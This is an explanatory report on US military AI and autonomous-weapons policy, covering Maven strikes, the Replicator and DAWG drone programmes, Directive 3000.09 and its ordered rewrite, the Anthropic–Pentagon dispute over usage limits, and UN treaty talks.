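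By November 2026 Palantir was emphasising the protection of civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The day that article appeared, the monitoring group Airwars published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia, where American forces introduced its AI in December 2017. Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm to civilians, and reported that harm rose after its introduction. That isn't enough to blame the software, since the number of strikes it assisted remains classified and other aspects of the war could have changed in the same months.

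According to Shabibi's investigation, while American special forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019, Maven's AI detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who survived but lost his right arm, said he and his two friends in the vehicle were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died.

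The software correctly detected a vehicle, so a guarantee against invented facts would have made no difference. A person decided to attack it, which met the formal requirement for human approval. But the commander needed to know who was inside, and the detection could not show that. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

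## Pentagon drone programmes, US policy and the UN talks

Gault's confirmed work only briefly covers the Pentagon's current effort to buy thousands of drones and the rules meant to govern it. The commander in Syria had one vehicle to judge and could have asked for a closer look before attacking, but nobody can look closely at every target when hundreds of drones arrive together.

### Replicator and its successors

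There is no confirmed article or podcast episode by Gault about Replicator, the Pentagon's best-known attempt to buy cheap drones in bulk.

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator programme in August 2023. According to The Intercept (2024), the plan was to field thousands of "all-domain, attritable autonomous" systems, including self-piloting ships, large robot aircraft and swarms of small kamikaze drones. "Attritable" means cheap enough to lose. The Pentagon hoped to use these machines to overwhelm China's armed forces, which outnumber America's. Hicks set a deadline of two years.

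Replicator uses "autonomous" more loosely than Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. A boat that steers itself across a strait counts as autonomous even if a person chooses its targets. The number of Replicator systems is therefore a poor measure of how many autonomous weapons the United States has under the directive's definition.

By August 2025 the Pentagon had reportedly fielded hundreds of systems, not thousands. Responsible Statecraft, drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, attributes the shortfall to systems that were unreliable, too expensive or too slow to make. A few were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when the Pentagon picked them. At a Brookings (2025) discussion in the month of the deadline, a speaker recalled the early days as a time when "the chalkboard was erased, the sky was blue" and the Pentagon welcomed ideas of every kind.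 That openness may help explain why it chose drones that did not exist yet.

The most serious shortage was software. The Pentagon struggled to buy programs that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them. Without such software, each additional drone needs its own pilot, as in Ukraine's Spider Web raid.

Software that lets one person run a hundred drones makes it harder for that person to approve each target. Suppose, as an invented example, that the operator spends thirty seconds on each proposed target, which is a short time to decide on a strike. A hundred targets then take fifty minutes, and a small drone's battery may not last that long. The commander can send fewer drones at a time, approve targets in batches, or let the drones choose. Hicks presented Replicator mainly as a way to field large numbers of drones, but using that many drones pushes an army towards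 autonomous weapons even if it never set out to build them.

Hicks still defends the initiative. The author's note to Hicks (2026), an article on Replicator, lists it among innovations that "sped and scaled needed capability fielding". The claim about speed is reasonable, since American weapons programmes often take a decade or more and Replicator produced hundreds of drones in two years. The claim about scale is weaker, because Hicks had promised thousands to impress China, which would notice the shortfall.

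The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, then handed Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organisation within US Special Operations Command. Despite the missed target, the Pentagon requested more than $54 billion for DAWG for 2027, compared with the about $1 billion it had planned to spend on Replicator's first two years.

The management of the Pentagon's drone programmes has kept changing. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems in July 2026. On 30 September he proposed a much bigger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the armed forces' scattered drone efforts together under a four-star officer.

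The team planning the command is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen beat a larger, armoured French army. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, points out that France won the war. The project's chief executive is Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs energy trader on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit. In a memo of 30 November, West and a colleague set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a nominee to lead the command and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating.

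A new command of this kind needs legislation. The memo gives the team until the end of December to confer with Congress about letting the command buy equipment and act in some ways like a separate service. If Congress passes nothing, the two officials wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." DAWG's future remains unclear.

The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and sustain them in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone cost. Replicator had much the same aim.

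### How Directive 3000.09 works

Gault has no confirmed story about the directive either. The closest is a 404 Media piece from around December 2025 about Hegseth's statement that a new Pentagon chatbot based on Google's Gemini would make America "more lethal". The directive does not apply to the chatbot because it is not a weapon.

An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from senior officials twice, as DefenseScoop (2023) explains. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before the weapon reaches the troops, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

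The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review, along with some autonomous weapons that work under an operator's supervision, such as those that protect a base or ship from a salvo of missiles. A person can't approve each interception in the few seconds available, and the targets are objects rather than people.

The drone from the petrol-station example would need no senior review if it waited for the operator to tap a canister, but it would need both approvals if it picked the canister itself. A manufacturer in a hurry therefore has a good reason to start with the version that waits for the operator.

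Weapons that go through the process must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This wording does not require a human to approve each attack. A commander who decides where and when to launch has exercised some judgment, and the reviewing officials decide whether it is enough. Developers must also verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions.

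The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023). This exception could matter a great deal, because an army would most want to skip the review during a war.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the process is in practice. As of 2019, no weapon had gone through it. Breaking Defense suggested that either nobody had proposed a weapon that was both autonomous enough and potentially lethal, or such a programme had received a waiver. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

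Many people mistook the original 2012 directive for a ban. Human Rights Watch called it "the world's first moratorium" on these weapons, which Lawfare considers a mischaracterisation because the policy did not forbid anyone to develop or use them. Its apparent ten-year limit was standard in every Defense Department directive. A former official whose office wrote the 2023 version recalls in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups imagined "killer robots in the basement", while many people in the Pentagon believed the weapons were prohibited.

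Even a strict directive would leave gaps. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, the police or border control.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

In early 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were in a dispute over limits that the directive does not contain. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

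A senior administration official told Axios that both categories had large grey areas. The official argued that the Pentagon could not negotiate every use with a company or risk Claude unexpectedly refusing a task. The complaint is fair, given how much governments have struggled to define these weapons. According to a defence official in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief also raised an extreme case with the company, asking whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The two sides gave very different accounts of that discussion.

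The example is a good argument against an absolute rule. But it is a poor guide to most uses of autonomous weapons, because the target is clearly a weapon and has nobody inside. Someone could accept the example and still not want Claude to choose between people on a street.

Anthropic's case was mainly about reliability. In a statement reproduced in Malwarebytes' *Killer robots are here. Now what?*, the company called frontier AI systems "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and said it had offered to help the Pentagon improve them. It was not refusing military work. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* relays a Bloomberg report that the company had entered a $100 million contest with a proposal to use Claude to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a swarm. The proposal, which left targeting decisions to people,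 was not selected.

An objection based on reliability could stop applying once the models are reliable enough, and the two sides would then have to agree on what counts as reliable enough.

On 27 February the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits. In February and March it took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. One was a supply-chain designation, which Privacy International's *War Machines feat Stop Killer Robots and PAX* lists along with the resulting court case.

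Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The rejection did not quite justify that conclusion at the time, since a government can refuse to give a supplier a veto and still enforce its own rules. The conclusion became more plausible in June, when the White House ordered the Pentagon to rewrite those rules.

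### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also requires a review every year, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the policy's first fixed revision cycle. One aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

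The deadline for a revision was 3 September, but it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met it. The approval process described above is from the 2023 version.

There is a respectable case for an update. The former official in War on the Rocks argues that jamming in Ukraine has shown the need for AI-enabled weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

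Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, objected to the pace. In a letter to Hegseth, which DefenseScoop obtained and reported in *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or local civilians. An ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could therefore trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident to drive American forces out of a country, which should worry even a general with no interest in arms control.

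Gallego also asked whether DAWG, which was seeking $54 billion, had any staff dedicated to preventing and investigating civilian harm.

Other members of Congress want to put limits into law, where a defence secretary could not remove them by revising a directive. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, provisions in the annual defence bill would make some of the testing rules law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill also calls for human judgment but gives little detail on what that would involve.

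Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House Armed Services Committee proposal would go further, making the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. The directive could then cover software like the Palantir system Gault criticised in 2023. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said this would be a "big change".

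### The campaign for a treaty

Gault's confirmed work comes closest to covering the UN talks in his October 2026 interview with Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross, who favours banning only some autonomous weapons.

Stop Killer Robots has asked for more. In a statement for the campaign in Geneva, Human Rights Watch (2018) treated a ban and a requirement for "meaningful human control" as "two sides of the same coin". If the law requires real human control over an attack, a weapon that attacks without it is illegal. But governments can still dispute what counts as "meaningful". An officer who sends a drone to attack fuel canisters in one district for one hour has exercised some control, and a government that favours the drone will say that this is enough.

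The campaign's legal argument uses the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that protects people where no specific treaty does. The clause refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", and Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons would violate both. But public conscience is hard to measure, and governments that reject a ban are unlikely to accept a campaign group's reading of it.

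In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) illustrates the moral case with his experience leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them, because in close combat a soldier has to judge what people intend, such as whether a child crouching by a road is playing or planting a bomb.

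Ramos's story does not clearly favour human judgement over AI, since experienced soldiers with every advantage still made the mistake. He admits this, and thinks AI that could flag contradictions in the reports might have helped. The story is better evidence on accountability, because Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. If an autonomous weapon made the same mistake, the officer who launched it, the officials who approved it and the company that trained it could all blame one another.

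He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. That view fits Gisel's approach better than it fits a complete ban.

The United States and other countries investing in autonomous weapons have resisted a treaty since the talks began in 2014. The best humanitarian argument for their position is that the weapons could save lives. In Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024), some experts expect fewer casualties and less stress on soldiers, while critics fear indiscriminate killing and escalation between nuclear powers. There is little combat evidence yet for either prediction.

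A more practical objection is that a treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could remove a drone's need for human approval overnight. A country that complied might face an enemy that had secretly broken the treaty. This is a strong argument against relying on a treaty alone, but a weaker one against having a treaty at all, because states also ban things they can't fully inspect, and a ban would at least make an admitted use illegal.

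Any state in the CCW, the UN weapons convention that hosts the talks, can also block the treaty, because its members decide by consensus. After a 2021 meeting ended without a move towards a ban, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesman for the campaign, told Fortune (2021) that it was "a complete failure, a disaster really".

The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote, and in May 2025 states held consultations in New York under its authority. The consultations could not adopt a treaty, but they gave supporters of one a possible way round the veto. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines left the consensus talks in the 1990s and got their treaty in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

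Negotiators in Geneva took twelve years to reach consensus on September's description of autonomous weapons, and the November meeting produced only a promise of more talks. Supporters of a ban can wait for the next round or take the text to the General Assembly, where they would probably win the vote, but without the support of the countries that build the weapons.
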